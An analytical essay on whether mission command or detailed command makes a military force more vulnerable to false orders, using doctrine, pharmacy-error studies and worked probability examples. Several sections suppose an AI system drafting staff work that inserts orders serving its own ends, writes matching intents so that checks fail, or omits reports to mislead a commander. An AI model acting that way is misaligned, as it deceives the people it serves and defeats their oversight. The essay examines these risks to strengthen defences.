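# Mission command, detailed command and susceptibility to false orders

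## The two styles of command and what counts as a false order

Commanders differ in how much detail they put into their orders. In mission command, a commander gives subordinates a goal and its purpose and lets them decide how to achieve it. In detailed command, the commander prescribes their actions closely and expects strict compliance. Soldiers have argued about the two styles since the nineteenth century, mostly over which one wins battles.

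Much less attention has gone to which style makes a force harder to deceive through its own chain of command. Suppose a company receives an order that serves someone other than the commander whose name it carries. The author might be an enemy on the radio, a disloyal staff officer, or an AI system that drafts orders inside a headquarters. Would a company used to mission command be more likely to notice than one used to detailed command, and which would give the deceiver more to exploit? No published study appears to test this directly, so an answer has to rely on indirect evidence from doctrine, experiments on obedience and on how well subordinates understand their commanders, surveys of soldiers, and historical cases.

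### Tight rein, loose rein

The U.S. Marine Corps' doctrinal manual *Command and Control* (1996), also known as MCDP 6, states the contrast most clearly. It starts from the premise that commanders never know enough about a battle. One response, detailed command, is to try to know more, with a headquarters that processes huge amounts of information to remove as many unknowns as possible. The commander keeps tight control and makes decisions centrally, and the plan depends on strict obedience. Information flows up the chain of command and orders flow down.

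Mission command instead reduces the need for certainty. The commander explains the intent behind a mission and relies on subordinates to use their initiative and work out the details. Units coordinate with their neighbours as well as up and down the chain of command. They also rely on what the Marine Corps calls implicit communication, in which people who have trained together understand each other with very few words.

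The Marine Corps rates mission command as less vulnerable to disruptions in the flow of information. This claim is about lost communications, when subordinates who know the purpose can carry on without new orders. A force that copes well with lost communications could still respond badly to a forged message over a working radio.

The manual plainly favours mission command, so its account of detailed command is presumably less favourable than a defender's would be. It calls detailed command "coercive" and accepts it only for certain procedural or technical tasks. It does, however, describe the two styles as "theoretical extremes of a spectrum" and doesn't expect any commander to use either in its pure form.

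The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) treats the level of control as something commanders keep adjusting. They weigh the enemy, the terrain, the time available, how closely units must synchronise, the operation's risk and legal or ethical ambiguity, and the unit's training, cohesion, trust and shared understanding. The right level can change within a single operation. In an air assault, the flight and landing need precise timing, while the plan for the ground fight needs less detail. The same company can therefore land under something close to detailed command and fight under mission command an hour later, so comparing "mission-command armies" with "detailed-command armies" is rather crude. Practice also lags behind doctrine. Students at the US Army War College named bureaucratic routine in garrison among the things that inhibit mission command, according to the college's online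 journal, War Room.

Mission command comes from Prussia. In the decades after Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806 (ADP 6-0 misdates the battle to 1809), Prussian reformers came to think that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857, wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical detail to subordinates. The Germans wrote this method, *Auftragstaktik* or "mission tactics", into their drill regulations in 1888. It obliged officers to act on what they saw, even against earlier directives, as long as they stayed within the higher commander's intent. The US Army adopted the idea gradually. According to *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026), the requirement that every soldier know the intent of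 commanders two levels up comes from the Army's 1993 operations manual, and the term "mission command" dates from 2003.

It is not quite certain that the 2019 edition of ADP 6-0 is still in force. An August article, Nichols's *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026), links to a copy with a later file number, which may indicate a reissue. In March, an unofficial draft list from the Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa, USAREUR-AF's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), still gave the July 2019 date. In October, Berntsen and colleagues were still using the 2019 text's seven principles, so a new edition, if one exists, has probably kept the basics the same. Older Army texts also need some care because the Army used "mission command" for a philosophy, a warfighting function and the computer systems that support it, as the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches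 new mission command doctrine* (2019) explains. The 2019 edition uses the term only for the philosophy.

### Commander's intent and who writes it

A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and of the situation the commander wants at its end. The U.S. Army wants it to be no longer than a brief paragraph and easy for soldiers two levels down the chain of command to remember. Each commander's intent has to be consistent with the intent two levels up, so a company commander should know what the battalion and the brigade, the next two levels up, are trying to achieve.

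Mission orders are the written orders used in mission command. They follow the ordinary format, but the commander states the results to attain and leaves out how to attain them. Each task still has a who, what, when, where and why, with emphasis on the why.

ADP 6-0 requires commanders to "personally prepare" their intent and, where they can, deliver it face to face so that subordinates can ask about anything unclear. Other people usually write the rest of the order. The manual quotes Field Marshal William Slim, the British commander in Burma in the Second World War, on the dozens of operation orders issued under his name: "I never, throughout the war, actually wrote one myself." The only part he drafted was the intention. Staff-written orders are therefore normal, and a recipient who treated them as suspect would have to suspect nearly every order.

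Commanders also need to know how their subordinates understand their orders. In April 1864, during the American Civil War, Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman that he would not lay down a plan of campaign, only the work he wanted done, and asked Sherman to send his own plan as early as he could. In a reply dated six days later, Sherman explained how he meant to proceed and restated Grant's main aim in his own words. Armies now call this a back-brief, in which a subordinate explains to the commander how he or she understands the order and plans to carry it out. Back-briefs are usually used to catch misunderstandings, but they could also expose an order that the commander never gave, provided the reply reaches the commander and not whoever wrote the order.

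The U.S. Army also sets rules for departing from orders. Subordinates follow the plan until they realise that it no longer suits the situation. If time permits, they report the change and recommend a course of action. If they cannot reach the commander, or waiting would lose an opportunity, they must act within the commander's intent. The Army wrote these rules for changed circumstances, such as a blocked route or an enemy who is not where planners expected. A subordinate who suspects that an order is fake has to apply them to a situation they were not written for.

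### One bridge, two orders

An invented example shows what each style puts in a subordinate's hands. A battalion commander wants Company B to secure a bridge. In the detailed style, the order might read:

> Company B leaves the quarry at 0400 and follows Route Green, 1st Platoon leading. 1st Platoon takes positions on the west bank, north of the road, by 0530. 2nd Platoon crosses at 0540 and halts 200 metres past the far end. 3rd Platoon waits at the quarry. Engineers cut the wires on any demolition charges. Report each step. No one passes the 200-metre line without my permission.

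In the mission style:

> Brigade has to get its tanks over the river tomorrow night, before the enemy can reinforce the town on the far side. This battalion will provide the crossing. Company B secures the road bridge by 0600 and keeps it usable. By dusk I want the bridge fit for tanks and no enemy close enough to fire on it directly. Company C holds the ridge to your north; settle the boundary with its commander. Send me your plan by midnight.

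With the detailed order, the company commander knows where every platoon should be at 0540. She can guess from the line about the engineers that the battalion wants the bridge standing, at least for now. She cannot tell whether the battalion means to cross it, keep the enemy from crossing it, or distract attention from a crossing somewhere else. With the mission order, she has to write the timetable herself, but she knows what the bridge is for, who is waiting for it and which neighbour to talk to. Real detailed orders usually include some purpose, so the example exaggerates the difference between the two styles.

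At 0900 a message in the battalion commander's name tells the company commander to blow up the bridge and fall back to the quarry. If she has the mission order, she sees at once that this would strand the brigade's tanks. If she has the detailed order, she has a weaker clue, which is that her engineers have just spent the morning making the bridge safe. Either conflict gives her a reason to query the message, but neither proves it is a fraud, because her real commander might want exactly this if a large enemy armoured force were driving for the bridge.

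### False source and false purpose

A false order is an order given in a lawful commander's name that serves a purpose other than the commander's. The definition excludes both honest mistakes and any criminal order that the commander intends. Much of the research on obedience concerns improper orders from a genuine superior, so it applies to false orders only by analogy.

If an enemy operator with a stolen call sign sent the message about the bridge, it is a false-source order, because its author only pretends to belong to the chain of command. If a major in the battalion's own operations section wrote it while in the enemy's pay, and an unsuspecting clerk transmitted it on the right frequency with the right codes, it is a false-purpose order. Such an order comes through the real chain of command, and only its true purpose is hidden.

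The company commander can test the message in two ways. One is a source check, in which she confirms that the order comes from the person or headquarters it names. If an enemy operator sent the message, she can expose it by calling battalion, which knows nothing about any demolition. If the major sent it, the same call may well backfire, since the message did come from battalion and battalion will confirm it. The source check still works if she insists on speaking to the battalion commander in person and he has never seen the order. But if the major has already talked him into approving it on some pretext, the battalion commander, the highest authority she can reach, will sincerely confirm it.

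In a purpose check, she asks whether the order makes sense given what she knows of the commander's intent. The check doesn't depend on who sent the message, so it can catch the major as well as the enemy operator. But she needs a true statement of the intent to compare the order against, and a careful deceiver will write an order that fits it. An order to push 2nd Platoon onto an exposed hill "to keep enemy fire off the bridge" would pass the check, even if the major had chosen the hill because enemy guns already covered it.

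An AI system that drafts staff work could introduce a false-purpose order even if every human in the chain is loyal. The system might write an order that serves its own ends, either because training left it with goals its developers did not intend or because somebody tampered with it. A staff officer reads the draft, finds it competent and forwards it, and the commander approves it. Everyone below then receives a genuine order from genuine officers. The system needs no rank, because an order gets its force from the commander who adopts it. The Marine Corps points out that even a human staff is outside the chain of command and has no formal authority unless the commander delegates some. If someone telephoned to check the order, the officers who passed it on would defend it in good faith, whereas the corrupt major would have to lie.

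Nichols reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI service, reached 1.5 million users in six months. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes how writers at the directorate that prepared ADP 6-0 now work with generative AI. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) proposes that AI distil guidance on its way to the troops at the front. None of this is evidence that an AI system has slipped its own aims into an order. But the purpose check could fail if the same software words both the order and the intent, because the company commander would be comparing two texts written by the deceiver.

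### Noticing, acting and the deceiver's gain

A force's susceptibility to false orders depends on whether anyone notices that an order is false, whether noticing changes what the force does, and how much the deceiver gains. A style of command could do well on one of these and badly on another.

A short story at the front of the Marine Corps manual shows that noticing a bad order is separate from deciding what to do about it. A battalion commander tracking units on a screen spots what looks like a perfect approach up a draw, a small valley, and orders a platoon to take it. The lieutenant there can see that thorny undergrowth chokes the draw and that a better concealed route lies less than 200 yards ahead. She immediately recognizes that the order is bad and assumes somebody at battalion has the map at the wrong scale again. She is more or less right, but she would probably have assumed the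 same if an enemy had sent the message, so seeing that an order is foolish doesn't mean she would detect a false one. She must also decide whether to obey. If she does, she expects complaints about her slow advance, and if she takes the better route, she expects trouble for disobeying. The scene ends with her cursing the tracking equipment, and then the way her superiors use it.

A deceiver gains more the further a false order gets before somebody stops it, and the harder its result is to undo. A demolished bridge is harder to undo than a company's march to the wrong riverbank. A false order can help the enemy even if nobody obeys it. If a company starts telephoning battalion about every odd instruction, it will move more slowly, which partly achieves the aim of an enemy who wanted the brigade's tanks to cross the river late.

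## Theory: when knowing the purpose helps a subordinate notice

The argument that mission command protects a force against false orders depends mostly on the recipient checking an order against the mission's purpose, and on how much information the recipient has to compare it with.

### What a recipient can compare

The U.S. Marine Corps divides every mission into a task and the reason for it, and expects the reason to stay valid longer than the task. Instructions about where to stand and when to move can go out of date within hours. Until the brigade's tanks have crossed, the company commander at the bridge can check each new task against the same reason. Because the U.S. Army wants her to know the brigade's intent too, she can ask whether demolishing the bridge would help the brigade as well as the battalion.

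The detailed order for the bridge doesn't state a purpose and would fit several, so a false order that suits any of them will look acceptable. She could compare the new order with the old one, but new orders are meant to change old ones, and under detailed command she expects changes to arrive without an explanation. She therefore learns little when this morning's timetable conflicts with last night's. A conflict with the purpose would be better evidence of a false order, because commanders change their purposes less often than their timetables.

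Recipients also see things that headquarters cannot. In the story at the front of the Marine Corps manual, a helicopter crew spots an enemy armoured column in an area that planners had judged impassable. The pilot lands beside a friendly unit and tells its captain, who realises that his battalion's plan is now useless but that its aim, to find and destroy the main enemy force, still holds. He radios to speak to the battalion commander personally.

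Local facts could also expose a false order. Suppose the message about the bridge gives enemy tanks approaching from the north as the reason, but the road to the north is empty. The company commander can then notice a false statement as well as a strange task. A subordinate under detailed command can see the same empty road, but if her order gives no reasons, it contains no claim about the enemy for her to check.

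A back-brief can expose a false order even if the subordinate suspects nothing. Marine Corps University's *Brief Purpose* describes a version in which the senior commander looks for discrepancies between his subordinates' plans and his own. If a corrupt major has slipped a task into the order, the company commander will describe it in good faith, and the battalion commander will hear about a task he never set. He could also catch it if the company commander only recited a timetable, but he would have to pick it out of a long list of times and places. A subordinate who has to explain the purpose of each task is also more likely to notice one that doesn't fit.

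Neighbouring units can also help notice a false order. The commander of Company C, on the ridge, has agreed a boundary with Company B, so he should know roughly what B is doing and why. If B starts packing up, he can ask why. But the U.S. Army also wants commanders to trust their neighbours' initiative, and a trusting neighbour may assume that B's commander has a good reason.

This takes competence. In Stouffer and Farley's international research collection *Command Intent* (2008), the Canadian colonel Bernd Horn warns that mission command doesn't suit every person or situation, and that inexperienced juniors may not manage it. A lieutenant has to be able to work out which tasks would serve a purpose in order to recognise one that would defeat it. Measuring how reliably trained officers read a commander's intent takes experiments.

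### Evidence from pharmacies

Pharmacists do something close to a purpose check every day. A prescription is a doctor's instruction, and the pharmacist has a duty to question it if it looks wrong. In North America, however, the law does not require the doctor to state what the drug is for. Mercer, Carter and colleagues (2021), in *Including the Reason for Use on Prescriptions Sent to Pharmacists*, give the example of a blood-pressure drug prescribed for nightmares after trauma. A pharmacist who didn't know the reason might well think the prescription was a mistake.

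Mercer and colleagues found nine relevant studies, and all nine supported stating the reason on safety grounds. At one Saudi hospital, pharmacists used the stated reason to identify 35% of the prescribing errors they flagged, though it is unknown how many they would have caught without it. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems* (Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies. In one, which had no control group, the share of prescriptions with problems that needed the pharmacy to step in fell from 3.9% to 1% after prescribers began adding the diagnosis. A randomised trial found a larger effect: prescribers who entered the purpose first and then chose from suggested drugs had an error rate of 5.5%, against an average of 29.7% on two existing systems. But the trial tested the people who write the orders, so it is stronger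 evidence about preventing mistakes than about catching them.

A stated reason can also be worthless. Some doctors at the Saudi hospital got past the compulsory field by typing stray characters. Feather and colleagues report that junior doctors often copy out medication orders without necessarily knowing what they are for. Presumably some statements of intent are also written only to meet a requirement, or copied by someone who doesn't know the purpose. These studies also concern honest errors, whereas a deceiver would supply a convincing reason or forge the intent itself.

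### How often an odd order is false

If an order looks odd to the company commander, she can use Bayes' rule to work out the chance that it is false. To do so, she needs to know how common false orders are, how often a false order looks odd, and how often a genuine one does.

Nobody has measured any of them, so every input here is an assumption. Let 1 order in 1,000 be false, and let 5% of genuine orders look odd to the people who receive them. Under mission command, let 60% of false orders look odd, because recipients can compare them with the purpose. Under detailed command, let only 15% look odd. Out of 100,000 orders, 100 are then false and 99,900 are genuine:

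| Out of 100,000 orders | Mission command | Detailed command |
|---|---|---|
| False orders that look odd | 60 | 15 |
| Genuine orders that look odd | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| All orders that look odd | 5,055 | 5,010 |
| Chance that an odd order is false | 1.2% | 0.3% |

The last row is the first row divided by the third. As a formula:

P(false, given odd) = P(odd, given false) × P(false) ÷ P(odd)

For mission command, this gives 0.60 × 0.001 ÷ 0.05055, or about 0.012. The calculation is simpler with odds. Before she reads the order, the odds that it is false are 1 to 999. Under mission command, a false order is 12 times as likely to look odd as a genuine one (60% against 5%), so if the order looks odd, the odds that it is false rise to 12 to 999. Under detailed command, a false order is only three times as likely to look odd, so they rise to 3 to 999.

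On these assumptions, mission command makes her suspicion about four times as informative, but it is still wrong almost 99 times out of 100. Genuine orders are so much more common than false ones that even if only a small share of them look odd, those still far outnumber the false orders. The assumed rate of one false order in 1,000 is probably far too high for most armies in most weeks, and a lower rate would reduce both percentages further.

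The 5% figure, the share of genuine orders that look odd, matters most for the comparison, and there is no good reason to think it is the same under both styles. If knowing the purpose explains most of the genuine orders that would otherwise look odd, the figure might fall to 1% under mission command, and an odd order would then have a 5.7% chance of being false. But a subordinate who knows more about the plan can also find more to question. If 20% of genuine orders looked odd to her, the chance would drop to 0.3%, the same as under detailed command. She would still notice 60 false orders for every 15 that a counterpart under detailed command noticed, but she would raise about four times as many queries. In the pharmacy studies, stating the reason tended to reduce calls to doctors, which suggests that the figure falls.

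Hospital records show how rarely a mismatch between an order and its purpose signals an error. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors* (Galanter, Bryson and colleagues, 2014) studied a Chicago hospital system whose software warned prescribers when they ordered certain drugs for patients with no matching diagnosis on record. Of 127,458 warnings, 176, or one in 724, led a prescriber to catch a confusion between two similar drug names. The true share of errors was higher, since the study counted only one kind of error and busy prescribers may have clicked past some warnings that were right. The warnings also went to the person who wrote the order, whereas the company commander has to judge an order written by someone else.

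The warnings' success rate varied widely between drugs. Warnings about nitroprusside caught an error in 6 cases out of 19, a tiny sample, while those about simvastatin caught one in 13,625. The same researchers had found earlier that such warnings work well for drugs with few legitimate uses and badly for drugs with many. The same probably holds for military orders. A brigade has few legitimate reasons to blow up a bridge it needs that night, but it could have dozens for moving a platoon 300 metres to the left. A purpose check should therefore work best against drastic orders and worst against small, ordinary ones.

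### Why a query beats a refusal

With a 1.2% chance that the order is false, the company commander should not refuse it. Refusing would make sense only if obeying a false order would do more than 83 times as much harm as refusing a genuine one. Under detailed command, it would have to do more than 333 times as much. If the demolition order is genuine, enemy armour may be heading for the bridge, so refusing it could be as disastrous as obeying a false one.

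Asking does much less harm. A query is worthwhile if the harm it causes is less than the harm from obeying a false order multiplied by the chance that the order is false. Suppose that losing the bridge would delay the tanks by two days, and that a minute's delay to a genuine demolition is no worse than a minute's delay to the tanks. She could justify spending up to about 34 minutes on a query under mission command, and about 9 under detailed command. If a query has only an even chance of exposing a false order, both figures halve. They also shrink if the enemy really is close, because each minute of delay then does more harm.

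She can also look for more evidence before she calls anyone senior, by asking Company C what it can see from the ridge. Suppose an empty road is ten times as likely if the order is false as if it is genuine. If Company C reports no enemy armour, the odds that the order is false rise from 12:999 to 120:999, a chance of about 11%. That is still too low for a flat refusal in most cases, but it would justify a longer delay and a more insistent call.

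The wording of the query matters, because anyone who saw the order leave the headquarters is likely to answer yes to "Is this order genuine?" If the subordinate instead asks "Are the brigade's tanks no longer coming this way?", whoever answers has to consider the purpose, and if the battalion commander answers in person, he may realise that something has gone wrong. The U.S. Marine Corps wants important information to pass directly between the people concerned, by voice where possible, because everyone who handles a message changes it. This advice was meant to limit honest distortion, but it also helps against a dishonest clerk.

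Computerised ordering hasn't eliminated prescribing errors, so pharmacists routinely review orders and consult the prescriber when something needs clarifying, as *Evaluation of Pharmacy Inquiries in Physician Order Reviews for Medication Safety* describes. Mercer and colleagues discuss a Dutch children's hospital where prescribers rejected up to half of the pharmacists' recommendations as late or irrelevant, and think that better information about the reason for a drug would have helped. An officer who knows the purpose of an order can likewise ask a more precise question than one who only feels uneasy.

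U.S. Army doctrine is mixed on whether subordinates should ask before acting. Wherever possible, they should report what they intend to do and then do it "unless their commander specifically denies them permission." Such a report could be a very easy way to check an order. If the company commander reports at 0905 that she will fire the charges at 0930, a battalion commander who never wanted a demolition has 25 minutes to stop her. But silence counts as consent, which is dangerous if an enemy is jamming the radio or the corrupt major is taking messages. Because a demolition can't be undone, she ought to wait for an answer.

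Other parts of the doctrine favour action. The Army's rule about acting when an opportunity would otherwise be lost applies even to subordinates who are unsure whether to ask first. The Army also reprints a passage from its 1941 field manual under which inaction draws harsher censure than an error of judgement. An officer trained on this advice may know exactly why an order looks wrong and still feel that asking would look timid. Mission command gives her better grounds for a query, but commanders have to teach the habit of asking as a separate skill.

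Recipients would also waste many queries on genuine orders. On the original assumptions, about one query in 84 would expose a false order under mission command, and about one in 334 under detailed command. Commanders would have to tolerate these queries without snapping at people.

### Eight units and one statement of intent

Many false orders would affect more than one unit, which gives the force more than one chance to notice. Suppose eight units each receive part of a false order, and each has a 20% chance of noticing something wrong. This assumed figure is lower than the 60% above because each unit sees only its own part of the plan. The chance that all eight miss it is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so at least one notices about 83% of the time. Weak individual suspicion can therefore add up to a fairly strong defence. But if each unit has only a 2% chance of noticing, at least one notices just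 15% of the time.

False alarms add up as well. If each unit finds 5% of genuine orders odd, at least one of the eight will query a genuine order about 34% of the time.

A large experiment on fraudulent email shows that a big organisation can cope with this. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) sent simulated phishing messages to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months and gave them a button for reporting anything suspicious. The reports made it possible to detect new phishing campaigns quickly, the workload stayed acceptable, and employees kept reporting over long periods. Armies could copy the button more easily than the training built into such exercises, which didn't make employees more resilient and could even make them more susceptible. The employees also had an easier task than the eight units, because they had to spot messages from a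 false source rather than a bad purpose behind a message from their real boss.

The 83% figure assumes that the units' chances are independent, so that one unit's failure to notice doesn't make the others more likely to fail. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet made the same assumption about juries. He showed that if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, call this result seemingly unrealistic. Jurors usually all see the same evidence, and if it is misleading, adding jurors doesn't help.

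The eight units are in the same position if they all judge the order against the same statement of intent. Suppose that half the time the statement is misleading in a way that makes the false order look reasonable to everyone, so nobody notices. For each unit's overall chance of noticing to remain 20%, it must notice 40% of the time when the statement is sound. At least one of the eight then notices 98% of the time when the statement is sound and never when it is misleading. That comes to 49% overall, compared with 83% if the units judged independently. With a hundred units, the figure would still be only 50%.

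Detailed command has a similar problem, because when no unit knows the purpose, none can use it to notice a false order. Under either style, it helps to have evidence that doesn't come from the statement of purpose, such as what a company can see from its own position, what a neighbour heard from the brigade commander last week, or a conversation with the commander himself.

### Secrecy, gap-filling and routine

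Commanders often have good reasons to withhold the purpose of an order. The U.S. Marine Corps itself wants command and control to help conceal "our true designs from the enemy". The enemy can uncover a whole operation by capturing a company commander who knows that the tanks cross tomorrow night, or by finding a lost notebook. But subordinates can often check an order against the commander's purpose without knowing the full plan. The instruction "Keep the bridge fit for tanks until I tell you otherwise in person" reveals neither the hour nor the objective, but it still conflicts with an order to demolish the bridge.

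This compromise doesn't work when a commander misleads his own troops about their purpose. If he tells a company conducting a feint that it is leading the main attack, its members will find his genuine orders odd and might find a false one sensible. In such operations, the force has to depend on source checks.

A more awkward objection is that mission command trains people to make sense of incomplete orders, and someone who is good at this may also make sense of a false one. The company commander might infer that the battalion wants the bridge gone because enemy armour has broken through, and the order would then no longer look odd. Across five studies in Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's *Hidden conflicts* (2012), people who had explained an inconsistency between statements then found it harder to detect. They had reinterpreted general statements as true only by default, much as "the brigade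 needs this bridge" might become "the brigade normally needs this bridge". *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data* (Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado, 2024) likewise describes people who invent extra assumptions to avoid revising a belief.

The objection is serious, although these studies did not involve soldiers or orders. If explaining away cut the share of false orders that look odd from 60% to 15%, the advantage in the Bayes example would disappear. The 2012 experiments also suggest a remedy. Control groups who judged which event was more surprising, without explaining the conflict, could still see it. A company commander might therefore do better to report the conflict before trying to explain it. She can also test her explanation. If enemy armour has broken through, Company C should be able to see or hear it.

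Defenders of detailed command can also point out that strict routine makes departures conspicuous. If a convoy always leaves by the east gate with two escorts, an order to leave by the west gate with none will stand out even to a driver who doesn't know the convoy's purpose. Pharmacists rely heavily on this kind of check. In *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care*, a study from Saudi Arabia, they caught most errors by comparing prescriptions with standard references, for example by recalculating a dose from the child's weight. Feather and colleagues also cite a study of meningitis drugs in which orders that used pre-written text had an error rate of 19.8%, compared with 43.2% for the rest.

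In procedural work such as guarding ammunition or running convoys, then, the 15% assumed for detailed command may be much too low. It is more plausible in battle, where orders change too often for anyone to form a routine. Soldiers under mission command have routines too. The U.S. Army tells commanders to leave standard procedures out of mission orders because everyone should already know them, so a driver in a mission-command army can be just as surprised by the west gate.

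## Theory: what each style offers a deceiver

A deceiver's chances of success depend on the force's style of command and on how much he knows about its plans. An insider who typed up the platoons' positions that morning faces different obstacles from an outsider who has to guess them.

### Outsiders and insiders

An outsider may have a radio, a stolen call sign and a fair idea of how the battalion words its orders, but he cannot see the force's plans and has to guess them. An insider can see the plans, usually through his work. A corrupt major in the operations section is an insider, and so is an AI system that drafts the battalion's orders, because it needs data on where the units are and what they are doing. An enemy who has broken into the battalion's computers and reads its plans also counts, however far away he is.

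Outsiders mostly send false-source orders and insiders mostly send false-purpose ones, but there are exceptions. An enemy who has broken into the computers knows as much as the major, but if he sends his own message by radio, the unit that receives it can expose him by calling battalion.

Under mission command, an insider at headquarters knows far more than the people he deceives with false orders. Matei and Reed, citing work by Witt and Matei, describe detailed data flowing up from the field to headquarters and short directives about intent flowing back down.

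*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), a classic paper in computer science, shows why insiders are harder to stop. It considers how loyal generals can agree on a plan when some of their colleagues are traitors. Suppose a commander and two lieutenants communicate only by word of mouth. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him the commander said "retreat". One of them is lying, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. With spoken messages, a group with m traitors needs at least 3m + 1 members for the loyal ones to be sure of agreeing.

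Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit. A traitorous lieutenant can no longer invent an order from a loyal commander. A traitorous commander can still sign "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, but the lieutenants will catch him when they compare their orders.

However, the solution only guarantees that loyal lieutenants all obey the same order, and that they obey a loyal commander. Lamport and colleagues don't try to define a bad plan. A traitorous commander who signs the same ruinous order for everybody violates neither condition. Signatures verify who sent an order, so they stop outsiders, but they expose an insider only if he signs conflicting orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a nuclear command system that displays flawless logs of secure authentication while its internal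 workings favour a harmful action.

### Ten details or three

A forger also has to get the facts right. Recipients can check details they already know or can look up, such as the name of a route, which platoon is at the quarry, or whether the company has engineers. They can't check a new start time, because they have nothing to compare it with. Detailed orders usually contain more checkable details than mission orders, so a forger has more to get wrong.

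Suppose a detailed order contains ten checkable details and a mission order three. An outsider gets each one right 80% of the time and an insider 99% of the time. The recipient checks them all and rejects the order if any is wrong. Suppose too that the details are independent, so that getting one right doesn't make the next more likely to be right. All of this is assumed, not measured. If p is the chance of getting one detail right and n is the number of details, then:

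P(order passes) = pⁿ

| | Three details | Ten details |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider, 80% right on each | 51% | 11% |
| Insider, 99% right on each | 97% | 90% |

The seven extra details cut the outsider's chance to about a fifth of what it was, but lower the insider's by only seven percentage points. Detail therefore protects mainly against people who don't know the plan.

Assuming that a deceiver gets each detail right or wrong independently makes detailed command look safer than it is. An outsider who finds a lost notebook gets all the details right together. If he has the notebook 80% of the time and gets everything wrong otherwise, he is still right about each detail 80% of the time on average, but his false order now passes 80% of the time, whether it has three details or ten.

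Recipients can't be this strict in practice either. If the real staff also get each detail right 99% of the time, about 10% of genuine ten-detail orders contain a mistake, and a company commander who rejected every such order would soon be relieved of command. If she allows one mistake per order, the outsider's chance of passing with ten details rises from 11% to 38%.

An AI system might not reach 99%. *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026), a Modern War Institute article, describes using AI tools to draft brigade orders during a training exercise. The tools produced wrong unit names, inverted phase lines (map lines used to coordinate movement), control measures that didn't exist, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. An AI insider that got each detail right 95% of the time would pass the ten-detail test only 60% of the time.

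But the section chiefs in that exercise caught the errors before the orders went out, and this kind of checking could help a deceiver. A section chief who finds an inverted phase line in a draft will assume it is an ordinary mistake, correct it and send the order on, and if the order is false, his correction will make it more convincing.

### How a false intent spreads

Subordinates under mission command who accept a false purpose will work out for themselves how to serve it.

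If the company commander comes to believe that brigade has given up its own crossing and now wants to keep the enemy from crossing the river, she will prepare to blow up the bridge without being told to. She will also consider how else the enemy might cross, remember a ferry two kilometres downstream that the deceiver may never have heard of, and send 3rd Platoon to sink it. She will explain the new purpose to the commander of Company C, who will probably help.

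The U.S. Marine Corps holds that people who act on their own initiative feel more responsible for the result and "act with greater vigor", which is one of its main reasons for wanting initiative. A deceiver whose purpose they had accepted would benefit just as much from that vigour.

Subordinates may also find a false intent harder to doubt once they have worked with it. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) observes that successful deceptions often overcome scepticism by making the target obtain or interpret the evidence. Under mission command, every subordinate has to interpret the intent to turn it into a plan. A company commander who has spent the evening planning how to defend a river has some stake in believing the river needs defending. Her back-brief could still expose the mistake if it reaches a commander who knows the real intent.

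Subordinates can also keep acting on a false intent after losing contact with headquarters. In July 1943, high winds scattered American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. According to the U.S. Army's ADP 6-0, small groups cut communications lines, set up roadblocks and attacked nearby enemy positions instead of hiding or spending hours trying to regroup, and the most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. ADP 6-0 rightly presents the episode as a model of initiative. But if someone had misled the paratroopers about their purpose before take-off, headquarters would have had great trouble correcting them because it would first have had to find them.

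Planting a false intent is the hard part, because the company commander already has a true one and a purpose check is best at catching drastic changes such as a sudden reversal. An outsider will rarely manage it unless he knows enough to give a good reason for the change. An insider can more easily reinforce something the commander already believes. The deception manual calls this Magruder's principle, that it is generally easier to maintain a belief than to change one. It is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general in the American Civil War who encouraged his opponent, George McClellan, to keep overestimating the size of the army he faced. An insider knows what the company commanders already believe about the operation and can build on it, while an outsider has to guess that too.

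### When one author writes the order and the intent

If a deceiver wrote both the order and the intent, the two will agree, so checking the order against the intent will falsely reassure the company commander.

The check may even lead the company commander to query genuine orders and obey false ones. If the real commander radios the company to keep the bridge intact, for example, his order conflicts with the false intent. The 60% detection rate assumed in the Bayes example would fall to almost zero, and extra units would hardly help, since all eight would be relying on the same false statement of intent.

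This arrangement already exists in training. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes an exercise at the U.S. Army's staff college in which an AI system played the corps headquarters for 61 students and produced, among other things, updated commander's intent. On operations, it is more likely that an AI system would draft the intent and a tired commander would read and approve it. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people who are formally in charge often defer to flawed AI recommendations, especially under great time pressure or when it is unclear who has the authority to intervene.

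A commander who has adopted a false intent will deliver and defend it with conviction. Lajeunesse and colleagues want units to bar AI systems from writing the commander's intent without explicit human validation. The rule is sensible, but it helps only if the commander does more than read a well-written draft and agree with it.

An insider can influence the battalion commander's intent even when the commander writes it himself. The U.S. Marine Corps notes that commanders above the smallest units get most of their information from other people, and warns that impressively displayed information appears especially reliable. If an AI system summarises the reports from the river and leaves out the ones that show the enemy withdrawing, the commander may sincerely decide to defend a river that the enemy isn't about to cross.

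### Sources the deceiver does not control

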